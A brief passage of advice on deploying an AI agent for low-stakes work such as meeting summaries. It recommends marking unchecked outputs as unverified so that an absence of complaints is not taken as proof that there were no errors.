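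For low-stakes work, such as summarizing internal meetings, a company may reasonably use the agent without any check. The company should then record the results as unverified, so that nobody later treats a lack of complaints as evidence that there were no errors.
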